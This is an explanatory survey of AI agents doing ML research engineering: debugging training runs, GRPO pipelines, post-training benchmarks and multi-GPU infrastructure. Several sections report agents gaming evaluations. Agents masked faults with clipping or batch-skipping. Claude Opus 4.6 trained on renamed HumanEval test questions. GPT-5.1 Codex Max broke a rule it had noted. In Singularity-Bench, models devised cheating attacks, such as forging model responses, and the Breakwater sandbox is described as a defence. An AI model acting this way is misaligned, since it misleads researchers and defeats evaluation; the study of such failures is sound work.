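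2. **Shrink it.** She tries one GPU, fewer layers and only the batch that failed. If the fault survives, a three-hour wait might become twenty seconds. But some faults need a large model or a long sum, and disappear when she makes the job smaller.
3. **Compare with a trusted implementation.** She sends the same batch through a slow, simple fp32 version and looks for the first layer where the outputs disagree. Some disagreement is normal, since one bf16 rounding can change a number by 0.4%. A difference of 30% after one layer is a bug.
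4. **Log norms for each layer.** A norm is the overall size of a list of numbers, √(Σ x²). If the norm of layer 17's slopes has been climbing since step 3,600, the trouble began 600 steps before the loss showed it.
5. **Bisect the changes.** If an older version of the code worked, she tests the version halfway between that one and the current one, and keeps halving the range. With 64 changes to search, she needs six tests.

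Bisection is much slower when the fault is intermittent. If a broken version fails in only half of its runs, an engineer needs five clean runs to cut the chance of wrongly clearing it to 1 in 32. Six tests can then take up to 30 runs. At six hours a run, that is seven and a half days, compared with a day and a half if each test took one run.

Much of this procedure suits an agent. An agent can add logging to every layer, write the comparison script and run a bisection overnight, and each of these tasks gives quick or clear results. It can also read far more code in an hour than a person can. Deciding what to rule out, and whether a smaller version still has the same problem, takes more judgement.

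The request itself can cause trouble. If the researcher asks the agent to stop the training from crashing, the agent can satisfy her by hiding the symptom. A common way is gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole set of slopes g when its norm exceeds a limit c:

if ‖g‖ > c, replace g with g × c/‖g‖

Gradient clipping is a sensible precaution against an occasional bad batch, and most large training runs use it. But if it acts on 95% of steps, something else is wrong, and the problem is easy to miss because clipping smooths the loss curve. Clipping also doesn't fix NaNs. If one gradient value is NaN, the gradient norm is NaN too, so a simple clipping routine turns every gradient value into NaN.

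Skipping bad batches can do more damage. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 flattery conversations are long enough to cause an overflow, and the agent adds a line that skips any batch whose loss isn't finite. Training finishes, but the model never learns from the longest conversations. The researcher might then report that flattery training has no effect in long chats. Skipping is sometimes correct, since standard fp16 software skips a step when its loss scale is too high, then lowers the scale. As with crashed rollouts, the program should print how many batches it skipped.

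She can also ask the agent for a cause and a prediction instead of a fix. If it blames softmax in layer 17, running only that operation in fp32 should stop the norm from climbing. If the crash goes away but the norm keeps climbing, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### OpenAI's tests on its own bugs

Public bug collections rarely include the problems that take up the most of researchers' time, but OpenAI has built two tests from such problems at the company. It reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

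The older test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The agent gets the code and the records of the run and has to explain an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on it in late 2025, and the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

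Scores were very low and did not rise with newer models. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI reports a top score of 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. In the GPT-5.5 card, it reports a top score of 5.8% among three models, from GPT-5.3-Codex. The test has 20 problems, so these scores equal an average of 1.7 and 1.2 solved, and the difference means little.

OpenAI dropped the test when it launched GPT-5.6 because a review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. OpenAI did not say how many. Even if half were impossible, the best score on the rest would have been only about 17%, so the solvable problems were probably hard for the models. Still, the 8.33% score is not a reliable measure of how well those models could debug.

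The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers took hours to days to solve them. The evaluation also includes six alignment-auditing tasks, in which the agent has to rediscover model misbehaviour or a badly designed training environment that OpenAI had found in real experiments, with no hint about what to look for.

| | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Internal Research Debugging Evaluation |
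|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 | 41 bugs, with six auditing tasks |
| Time the problem originally took | Over a day for a team | Hours to days for experienced researchers |
| Best score in the GPT-5.5 card | 5.8% | 50.5% (median) |
| Latest result | Retired | 78.05% (GPT-6 Astra) |

GPT-5.5 was hardly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at this test, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved on both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved again, to 78.05%, or 32 out of 41. With so few bugs, the standard error is about 6 points, but the rise from 50.5% is too large to dismiss as luck. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than the models they replaced.

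Astra's score is still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level OpenAI defines as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI chose debugging as an early signal because it requires a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. Debugging is only one part of such an engineer's job, so a model could pass this threshold and still be unable to do the rest.

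OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's success rate with very rough estimates of how long each bug had taken a person. In this analysis, an attempt passed if it gave any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation. Even by this generous standard, the model was less reliable on bugs with longer estimated times.

The test can contain only bugs that somebody noticed and eventually solved. A fault that made a model 2% worse without anyone noticing isn't among the 41. In most tasks, the agent also knows from the start that something is broken, which the flattery researcher didn't know when she first saw her results. The six auditing tasks are closer to her situation and to safety work in general, but the single overall score doesn't show how Astra did on them.

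### BuggyMLE

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform as the number of bugs increases. They built working code for 22 machine-learning competitions and had an agent insert faults anywhere from data loading to evaluation. Automatic checks kept a set of changes only if it crashed the program or clearly lowered its score, normally by more than three times the standard deviation of scores across clean runs. The agent under test got the broken code, a shell and a GPU, but not the original code or a list of the faults.

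A repair counts as full only if the score returns to at least 99% of the original, the program still uses the parts that contained the faults, and a judge model classifies every bug as fixed rather than masked by a workaround.

| Full repairs out of 22 | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
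| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on such repairs | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The larger number of bugs to fix explains only part of the drop in full repairs. If Claude Opus 5.5 fixed each bug independently at its single-bug rate of 95.5%, it would fully repair 79% of programs with five bugs and 63% of programs with ten. It repaired 32% and 14%, which corresponds to a rate of about 80% per bug, so each bug was harder to fix when others were present. The samples are small and the bugs differ between columns, but overlapping bugs would be expected to have this effect. When two bugs both lower the score, fixing one may improve it so little that the fix looks wrong.

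The agent can also stop too soon. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 restored the score on most of the 22 programs (at least 12) but fully repaired only three. At least three-quarters of the programs that would have passed on score alone therefore still had a bug.

An agent can recover a program's score without fixing every fault by improving something else. With one bug, Opus 5.5's repaired programs beat 57% of competitors on average, while the original, bug-free programs beat 49%. Such improvements help in a competition, but in research they can ruin a comparison, because the repaired program no longer implements the method the researcher set out to test. The researcher should ask for the smallest change that removes the fault and read the list of edits.

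Wu and colleagues found that every model they compared on visible and silent bugs fixed the silent ones much less often. They call a bug visible if it lowers the validation score, which the agent can see, and silent if it damages only the predictions on the final test data. In one silent case, the labels were off by one position, and the test score fell to 0.017 while the validation score stayed at 0.953.

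This supports the feedback explanation, since the code was ordinary and the agents had all of it. They also did worst on the bugs that the judge model rated most realistic, which were often plausible but poor choices, such as throwing away too many negative examples. Such choices aren't wrong in themselves, so reading the code carefully isn't enough to catch them.

The bugs in BuggyMLE are artificial, though a domain expert judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen ones plausible in real projects. The agent that inserted them sometimes added a comment defending the change, which might mislead another agent more than an ordinary typo would. Most of the bugs are faults in data handling and modelling rather than rounding errors in a large training run, so results on BuggyMLE are weak evidence of how well agents would find a bf16 weight that has stopped updating.

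Training on this kind of task helps. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fully repaired 16 single-bug programs, up from 3, after Wu and colleagues trained it on other broken programs of increasing difficulty. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of ordinary software repairs, also rose from 24% to 33%. Its results on building machine-learning solutions from scratch were mixed, so it learned more about repair than about machine learning in general.

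### Automatic checks during training

Software can catch some silent faults during a training run. TrainCheck (Jiang et al., 2025) checks invariants, which are conditions that should hold throughout a healthy run. For example, weights should change after each update, and copies of a weight on different GPUs should stay equal. A bug in the software used to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, made such copies diverge without stopping the run.

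TrainCheck records what happens in training programs that work, infers such rules from those records, and checks new runs against them, so engineers don't have to think of each rule in advance and write it by hand. The team reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

These checks help an agent the way good tests do. They fail almost as soon as a rule is broken and show which operation broke it, so the agent has something specific to investigate. A loss curve might take hours to look suspicious, and even then it doesn't show where the fault is.

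A test on twenty selected errors can't establish how often TrainCheck would miss a fault in ordinary work. Rules about the mechanics of training also can't detect when a run trains correctly on the wrong data. If the skipped conversations in the flattery experiment had been missing from the dataset, every weight would still have updated correctly. Comparing the number of conversations used in training with the 2,000 she wrote would reveal the problem in seconds.

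## Reinforcement-learning pipelines for language models

Fine-tuning on fixed text takes one program, but reinforcement learning takes at least three: one generates answers, another scores them, and a third trains the model on the results. When these programs are slightly inconsistent with each other, the reward often rises anyway, which makes many faults easy to miss. The best coding agents can still build a pipeline that performs as well as an expert recipe, at least when somebody else supplies the tasks and the scoring.

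### One training step

Suppose the flattery researcher now wants to undo the damage. She takes the flattering model, writes new questions in which the user states something false, and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it corrects the error and 0 if it doesn't. She trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it is a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. One step goes as follows:

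1. Sample a group of answers. Generation software, built for speed, writes eight answers to each question and records the probability of every token it chose.
2. Score them. For one question, two of the eight answers correct the error, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros.
3. Compute advantages. An advantage measures how much better an answer did than its group. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each good answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or +1.73, and each bad one gets −0.58.
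4. Recompute the log-probabilities. The training software runs the same tokens through the model again, because it needs to know how each token's probability depends on the weights.
5. Form the loss, which favours tokens from answers with positive advantages.
6. Update the weights.
7. Send the new weights to the generation software, which uses them for the next group.

Libraries such as TRL and verl contain complete versions of this loop, so an agent rarely has to start from nothing. The scoring needs the most thought. If all her questions contain false statements, a model that contradicts everything gets a perfect score, so she has to include some questions with true statements.

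### The GRPO objective

Training raises this quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( w × A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A ) − β × D ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The number of answers in the group, here 8 |
| Lᵢ | The number of tokens in answer i |
| Σᵢ and Σₜ | Sums over the answers and over the tokens in each answer |
| w | The importance ratio: a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it |
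| A | The answer's advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation, which is the same for all its tokens |
| clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) | w, moved to the nearest limit if it falls outside the range |
| ε | The clipping width, often 0.2 |
| D | An estimate of how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, p_ref/p − ln(p_ref/p) − 1 |
| p and p_ref | The token's probability under the current policy and under the reference model |
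| β | The weight of this penalty; at 0 the penalty disappears |

Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. Suppose several updates on the same batch raise the probability of a token in a good answer from 0.10 to 0.15. Then w is 1.5, above the limit of 1.2, so the clipped term stays constant and the token stops affecting the update. If the probability of a token in a bad answer rises by the same amount, the unclipped term is smaller, so training still lowers that probability.

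This formula makes the loss curve almost useless for judging progress. At the first update after sampling, every w should be 1, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the loss apart from the penalty is zero however well or badly the model answered. The model still learns because the gradient is not zero. Engineers therefore track the reward, the length of answers and the share of clipped tokens instead.

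### Averaging and normalisation

The factor 1/Lᵢ determines how much each token counts. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 900, each answer gets half the weight, so each token in the short answer gets 0.5% of the total and each token in the long one gets 0.056%. If both answers are wrong, training pushes down each token of the long answer only a ninth as hard, which weakens the incentive to keep wrong answers short.

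An alternative is to average over all 1,000 tokens at once. Every token then counts equally, but the long answer gets 90% of the weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, divides by a fixed constant instead, so that an answer's length doesn't change the weight of its tokens.

Code can also switch from one rule to the other by accident. When a batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, the program splits it into smaller pieces. If it averages over the tokens in each piece and then averages the pieces, the nine-to-one weighting returns whenever the two answers are in different pieces, even though the settings file specifies equal weight. A test with two answers of the same length would still pass, because both rules give the same result.

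Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose a judge model gives seven answers 0.70 and one answer 0.71. The difference is probably noise, but after division the 0.71 answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as the only correct answer among eight would get under right-or-wrong scoring. Dr. GRPO also drops this division, so the advantage would be less than 0.01. If all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

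The scoring program can also crash. Masters and colleagues found that, among popular libraries, Verifiers gives the affected answer a reward of zero, while TRL marks the reward as missing (NaN) before it computes the advantages. Suppose a group has six right answers and two wrong ones, and the scorer crashes on two of the right ones. Counting the crashes as zeros gives those two answers an advantage of −1, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. Leaving out the crashed answers gives the other right answers an advantage of +0.71 and the wrong ones −1.41.

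### The penalty and its reference model

The last term in the objective is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The reference model is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. If it gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, D is 0.5 − ln 0.5 − 1, or 0.19. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

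The objective therefore involves three versions of the model: the current one, the one that generated the answers, and the reference. They are identical at the start, so a program that confuses them passes a test on the first step. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, define the importance ratio against the reference model instead of the model that generated the answers. The error may be only in the paper, but in code it would limit what the model could learn. Suppose a token's probability was 0.10 under the reference model, 0.30 when the policy generated it, and 0.31 now. The correct ratio is 1.03, but the mistaken one is 3.1, far above the clipping limit, so a good answer would stop having any effect and the policy could not move far from where it began.

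*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line fault in how TRL weighted the penalty. When an older policy generated the answers, the code should have weighted each token's penalty by that token's importance ratio. According to Bajaj, it used the answer's average ratio instead. For a two-token answer with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, it would have used 1.0 for both tokens. The loss fell as usual, and the fault was found only when a contributor compared the code with the specification of DeepSeek-V3, an open model.

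Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the bug, but a test with two tokens and a hand-calculated answer would have failed immediately, as long as the two ratios differed. An agent can write such tests in minutes, but it must calculate the expected values from the formula, not from the code being tested.

### Which tokens count

Answers have different lengths, so the program pads the short ones with dummy tokens and uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros, to leave the padding out of the loss. The mask matters even more when the policy is an agent, because its transcript includes the output of the commands it ran, which the model should use as context but not learn to produce. If the policy writes 300 tokens and a command prints 5,000, a mask that includes the whole transcript means that 94% of the tokens in the loss are ones the model didn't write. Deleting the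 command output is also wrong, because the model would then train on the policy's next action without the output that led to it.

The end-of-text token is easy to mishandle. A model produces it to stop writing, but many programs also use it as padding. If the padding mask removes every copy, including the real one, the model gets no training on when to stop. In a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Shengyi Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 implementation details, several of them about padding and the end of an answer. Their models are old, but current pipelines still involve most of the same decisions.

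If the generation software sends plain text to the trainer, the trainer may split it into different tokens. For example, the policy may have generated "un" and "til", but the trainer may read them as the single token "until" and compute the probability of a token that the policy never chose. Masters and colleagues cite a public report of a tokenisation mismatch in verl that several users reproduced independently. Sending the original token IDs avoids the problem.

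Answers can also be stale, because generation is slow and many systems let the trainer update the weights while answers from older weights are still arriving. The importance ratio corrects for this only if its denominator is the probability recorded when the policy generated the token. If the program recomputes the denominator with newer weights, the ratio comes out close to 1 and the correction disappears.

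### Training-inference mismatch

Because of rounding, the generation and training programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the difference can become large over a whole answer.

If every token's log-probability is too high by 0.01, the error over 2,000 tokens adds up to 20, and the ratio for the whole answer is wrong by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If the errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.01, most of them cancel. The total is then typically 0.01 × √2,000, or about 0.45, and the ratio is wrong by a factor of about 1.6. In both cases each token's ratio is off by only about 1%, well inside the clipping range.

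Standard GRPO uses single-token ratios, so small errors don't compound across the whole answer. But a small error in a consistent direction still biases every update, and it can make a method that uses the ratio of the whole answer fail completely. The average size of the error doesn't show whether it has a consistent sign, so an engineer should check both.

Real mismatches can be larger than 0.01 per token. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches of 0.04 to 0.07 per token in the three best training systems that agents built for the benchmark. If errors of 0.05 were independent across tokens, the ratio for a 2,000-token answer would typically be wrong by a factor of about nine.

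The mismatch between the trainer's log-probabilities and those recorded during generation is easy to hide. The trainer recomputes the log-probabilities anyway, and if it uses its own values in the denominator of the probability ratio, every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, even when the two sets of values differ. Comparing the two sets directly measures the mismatch and takes a few lines of code.

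Engineers can partly correct for the mismatch between the trainer and the generator with truncated importance weights. These multiply each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its probability in the trainer to its probability in the generator, up to a limit. With a limit of 2, a token whose ratio is 3 gets a weight of 2, which leaves some bias but stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 used this method in *Singularity-Bench*. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected any update with too large a mismatch. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch itself by using the same operations in both programs, or by using fp16 instead of the less precise bf16.

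### Faults that the reward curve misses

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) tested whether a rising reward is evidence that a pipeline works, as researchers often assume. Gou and Lu used four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and moving a robot arm. They corrupted the data passing between the simulation and the trainer, for example by repeating an old observation, zeroing a reward or falsely reporting that an episode had ended. A corruption could affect a single value or every value.

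Checking whether the reward had risen enough caught at most 10% of faulty runs, unless every value was wrong. Comparing the final reward with those of ten healthy runs caught at most 21%. Changing the seed moved the final reward about as much as corrupting one value did, so the fault was hard to distinguish from normal variation. When every reward on the pendulum task was set to zero, the log showed the best possible score.

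Comparing the two sides directly worked much better. Gou and Lu recorded each step on both sides and checked whether the records matched. This caught all 585 faulty runs in which they tried it and added a median of 3% to the training time on the pendulum task. They defined a fault as a difference between the two sides, which makes the perfect score less surprising.

Most of the faults did little harm to the trained policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both reward checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy runs. The faults can still ruin an experiment, because an error in only one method's logged rewards looks like a difference between methods. Gou and Lu also warn that tasks with rare rewards or long episodes may be more sensitive to such faults, and language-model training often has both.

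For a language model, the same check would compare the tokens, recorded probabilities and rewards on each side. It would catch an answer that the trainer had split into different tokens, but not the TRL fault, which was in the formula rather than the data.

Haque and colleagues found similar silent failures in small language models with 70 to 410 million weights. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Some software combinations froze the added weights too, so the policy never changed even though the program still generated answers and computed a loss. Comparing the weights before and after one update would reveal this.

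They also saw importance ratios above a million in models with fewer than 200 million weights, which they attribute to the low precision of bf16. Rounding the final log-probabilities can't explain this on its own. bf16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so rounding two log-probabilities of that size changes their ratio by about 3% at most. A ratio of a million needs a difference of 13.8, so either larger errors arose earlier in the calculation or the policy had really changed. Switching the whole training loop to fp32, as Haque and colleagues did, would reduce the rounding errors but wouldn't correct a policy that had drifted.

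### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, usually with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do it alone. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method, as long as it doesn't train on the test questions or submit a different model.

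The best agent in that first comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. Comparing the agent's score with that of the base models given a few worked examples in the prompt is more informative.

| Average score | Function calls (BFCL) | School maths (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Competition maths (AIME) | All seven, weighted |
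|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1.5% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 1.7% | 45.0% | 31.5% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.9% | 41.0% | 24.7% | 5.0% | 23.2% |
| Developers' own versions | 85.0% | 87.0% | 71.5% | 29.2% | 51.1% |

On three of these four benchmarks, ten hours of work by the agent did no better than putting a few examples in the prompt. The exception was function calling, where the model must write a request to a program in an exact format. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach about 30% overall by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers.

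Agents seldom chose reinforcement learning. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it on 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. Both always applied it after supervised fine-tuning and used a simple check for the right answer as the reward. Sonnet scored lower than Opus overall, at 16.4%, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against GRPO.

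Avoiding reinforcement learning was often sensible. A base model answers 1.7% of the AIME questions correctly. If every question were equally hard, only 13% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain a correct one, and the other 87% would provide no training signal. *Singularity-Bench* provides some evidence that preparing the model matters more than the reinforcement learning itself. In one of its tasks, every model received the same five hours of GRPO at the end. An unprepared base model then averaged 9.5% accuracy, while the same model averaged 31.9% if Claude Opus 5.5 had prepared it first.

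Agents also misjudged how long training would take. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had only ten hours but started a job on 203,178 examples that needed almost 15. It lost nearly six hours before it switched to 20,000 examples, but still raised the trained model's HumanEval score from 0% to 37.3%.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol's model scored 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the developers' version, so it closed 79% of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's model beat the developers' version at function calling (93.5% against 84%) but was far behind in creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems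 that raised scores by organising the agent's work, for example into separate stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation.

OpenAI uses a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, with three base models, four benchmarks and five hours per task. Its reward is

reward = (trained score − base score) / (developers' score − base score)

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the base model scores 20%, the developers' version 80% and the agent's model 65%, the reward is 0.75. An agent that damages the model gets the same 0 as one that changes nothing. OpenAI kept the four benchmarks in the table above, all of which have answers that a program can check, and left out creative writing and health advice, which need a judge model. This makes the scoring more reliable but removes the tasks where rewards are hardest to design.

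### Cheating on PostTrainBench

In an extended set of PostTrainBench results, a judge model flagged 23 runs by five agents for training on test questions. Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied functions from HumanEval and changed only their names, adding "_custom". Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second with no flags, so a high score didn't require cheating.

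Some violations may have begun as mistakes. The function-calling dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it repeatedly. The same agent trained a model to 89% on that benchmark, compared with 67% for the developers' version. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, so the 89% presumably came from a run that the judge didn't flag, but the judge can miss violations.

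In long runs, agents can also break rules that they noted earlier. About two and a half hours into one task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After more than four hours of failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the agent's context. If so, repeating the rules at intervals would help, but removing the agent's access to those models would work better.

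### Singularity-Bench

PostTrainBench lets agents avoid reinforcement learning, but one of the six tasks in *Singularity-Bench* requires it. The other five are training a language model from scratch, preparing a model for reinforcement learning, building software that serves a large model, building a coding-agent program, and managing a cluster. Agents start from minimal code with no internet access. Zhou and colleagues compare each result with established human-built software on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks, while the other ten agents averaged 60% of the human level.

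In the reinforcement-learning track, the agent has 12 hours and four GB300 GPUs to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. The benchmark supplies 655 training tasks, isolated environments to run them in, and programs that check the results. The agent has to build the rest, including the code that computes the loss, generates attempts and transfers weights. It may not use supervised fine-tuning. The baseline is Miles, an open-source library with a published recipe for this model. The score is the average success rate on 73 tasks similar to the training ones and 100 from SWE-bench Verified, which the agent never sees.

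| Who trained the model | Similar tasks solved, of 73 | SWE-bench tasks solved, of 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32 | 33 | 38.4% |
| Miles recipe | 48 | 42 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 45 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 43 | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 35 | 51.7% |
| MiniMax M3, in Codex | 20 | 9 | 18.2% |

Three agents effectively tied with the expert recipe. Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 18 tasks that the other missed. These comparisons account for chance in the choice of tasks, but measuring chance variation in training would require repeated runs. Opus 5's model improved almost entirely on tasks like those it was trained on. With only 100 SWE-bench tasks, this could be chance, but if the pattern is real, averaging the two sets of tasks would hide it.

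The successful agents recorded the probabilities at generation, corrected for the mismatch, and made sure that low-precision rounding didn't erase their updates. Opus 5.5 tried each task four times and continued to eight only if some attempts had passed and others had failed, since a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped collecting attempts after 300 seconds per batch and dropped the groups that contained unfinished ones, which saves time but probably favours tasks with short solutions.

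None of the eight agents built on open-weight models improved GLM-4.7-Flash by more than chance could explain. Most of their faults were silent.

| Agent | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in Codex | It submitted a model after one update, and its export program left out part of the trained weights |
| Kimi K3, in Claude Code | It restarted each round from a bf16 copy, which erased almost every update |
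| GLM 5.3, in Codex | It made two updates and stopped after 1.5 of its 12 hours |
| MiniMax M3, in Claude Code | It chose a checkpoint for its 50% success rate, which it had measured on the previous checkpoint |
| MiniMax M3, in Codex | It trained almost entirely on attempts by the original model |

MiniMax M3 in Codex did the most damage to the model it trained. Two parts of its system identified the same model by different names, so health checks cancelled 224 of its 455 attempts. It then trained 72 times on a small set of old transcripts, counted 26 cancelled attempts as failures, and left out the command output between the policy's turns. The trained model often failed to stop. In 74 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, it reached the length limit at least once without issuing a command, compared with 24 for the original model. Because these faults occurred together, the results don't show which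 one caused the failure to stop.

Even the successful models changed in ways the score doesn't measure. On Opus 5's own test tasks, the average attempt grew from 19.4 turns to 29.6. Longer attempts cost more to run, and on the similar tasks some reached the time limit, which the original model's attempts never did.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents could cheat. They had several models invent attacks on the benchmark and told another model to carry them out. Under an ordinary evaluation framework, attacks succeeded on all six tasks. One replaced the software that serves the trained model with a program that returned forged responses. Their framework, Breakwater, keeps logs that the agent can't edit, stops leftover processes, and runs the agent's code with limited permissions. It blocked every attack they report, but they designed it after seeing how those attacks worked, so it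 may be less effective against new ones.

Neither benchmark tests reward design much. *Singularity-Bench* supplies the programs that check each solution, and agents in PostTrainBench used GRPO only where they could check the answer exactly. The flattery researcher can't check answers this way, so she needs a judge model to decide whether each one corrects the user's error. Training will reinforce any phrase that the judge wrongly rewards. If the judge gives the top score to "That's a common misconception" followed by agreement, the reward will rise while the model keeps agreeing, so she has to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers throughout the run.

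## Distributed training and multi-machine infrastructure

The flattery researcher's small model trains on one GPU, but a model with 70 billion weights would not fit. Mixed-precision training takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the bf16 weight, two for its gradient, four for the fp32 master copy and eight for Adam's two running averages. A 70-billion-weight model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, before the program processes any text. Agents can write code that splits a model across GPUs, but there is very little public evidence on how well they can keep thousands of GPUs working together for weeks.

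### Splitting a model across GPUs

| Method | What each GPU or group of GPUs gets | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and its own share of the batch | Slopes, which they average before each update |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, inside every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers, such as layers 1 to 10 | Results passing forward to the next stage, and slopes passing back |
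| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", sub-networks that each process only some tokens | Tokens on their way to an expert, and its output on the way back |

Large runs combine these methods. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter test model on 2,048 GPUs. Each layer is split across eight GPUs, the layers are divided into eight pipeline stages, and the whole arrangement is copied 32 times (8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048).

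The network limits which combinations of parallelism methods work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster where the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Tensor parallelism communicates inside every layer, so its GPUs have to be close together. Copies of the model can sit in different buildings because they exchange gradients only once per step.

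### Why one GPU can stop the rest

Most of this communication uses collective operations, in which every GPU in a group takes part. In an all-reduce, for example, four GPUs might have slopes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for the same weight. Each receives the average, 0.3, and makes the same update. No GPU can get the average until all four have sent their slopes, so one missing GPU stops its group. Because each GPU belongs to several groups, the stoppage soon spreads to the whole job.

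A slow GPU delays every step. If 2,047 GPUs finish in 10 seconds and one needs 13, the step takes 13. *SCOUT* (2026) cites a production study in which such slowdowns made large jobs take 1.34 times as long as normal on average.

Synchronisation also makes it hard to tell which GPU has failed. When one fails, all the GPUs stop at about the same time, and network traffic drops on every machine at once.

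### Tracing a hang

Wan and colleagues illustrate their method with a training job on 16 machines that hold four copies of the model. Each copy runs on a pipeline of four machines (0–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15). The job freezes while computing gradients, but no program has crashed, and the communication software normally reports nothing until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes expires.

ByteDance's monitoring system raises an alarm sooner, for example when network traffic has been at zero for ten minutes. It then collects a stack trace, a list of the functions currently running, from every process.

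| Machines | Where the program has stopped | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Averaging slopes with the other copies | They have finished their own work and are waiting for the fourth copy |
| 12 and 13 | Receiving data from another pipeline stage | The data has not arrived |
| 14 | Sending data to another stage | The transfer can't finish |
| 15 | Gathering the pieces of a split array | The hang probably started here |

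Twelve machines have the same trace, so the system treats them as healthy. The other four belong to one pipeline, and the system replaces all four with standby machines without working out which one is faulty.

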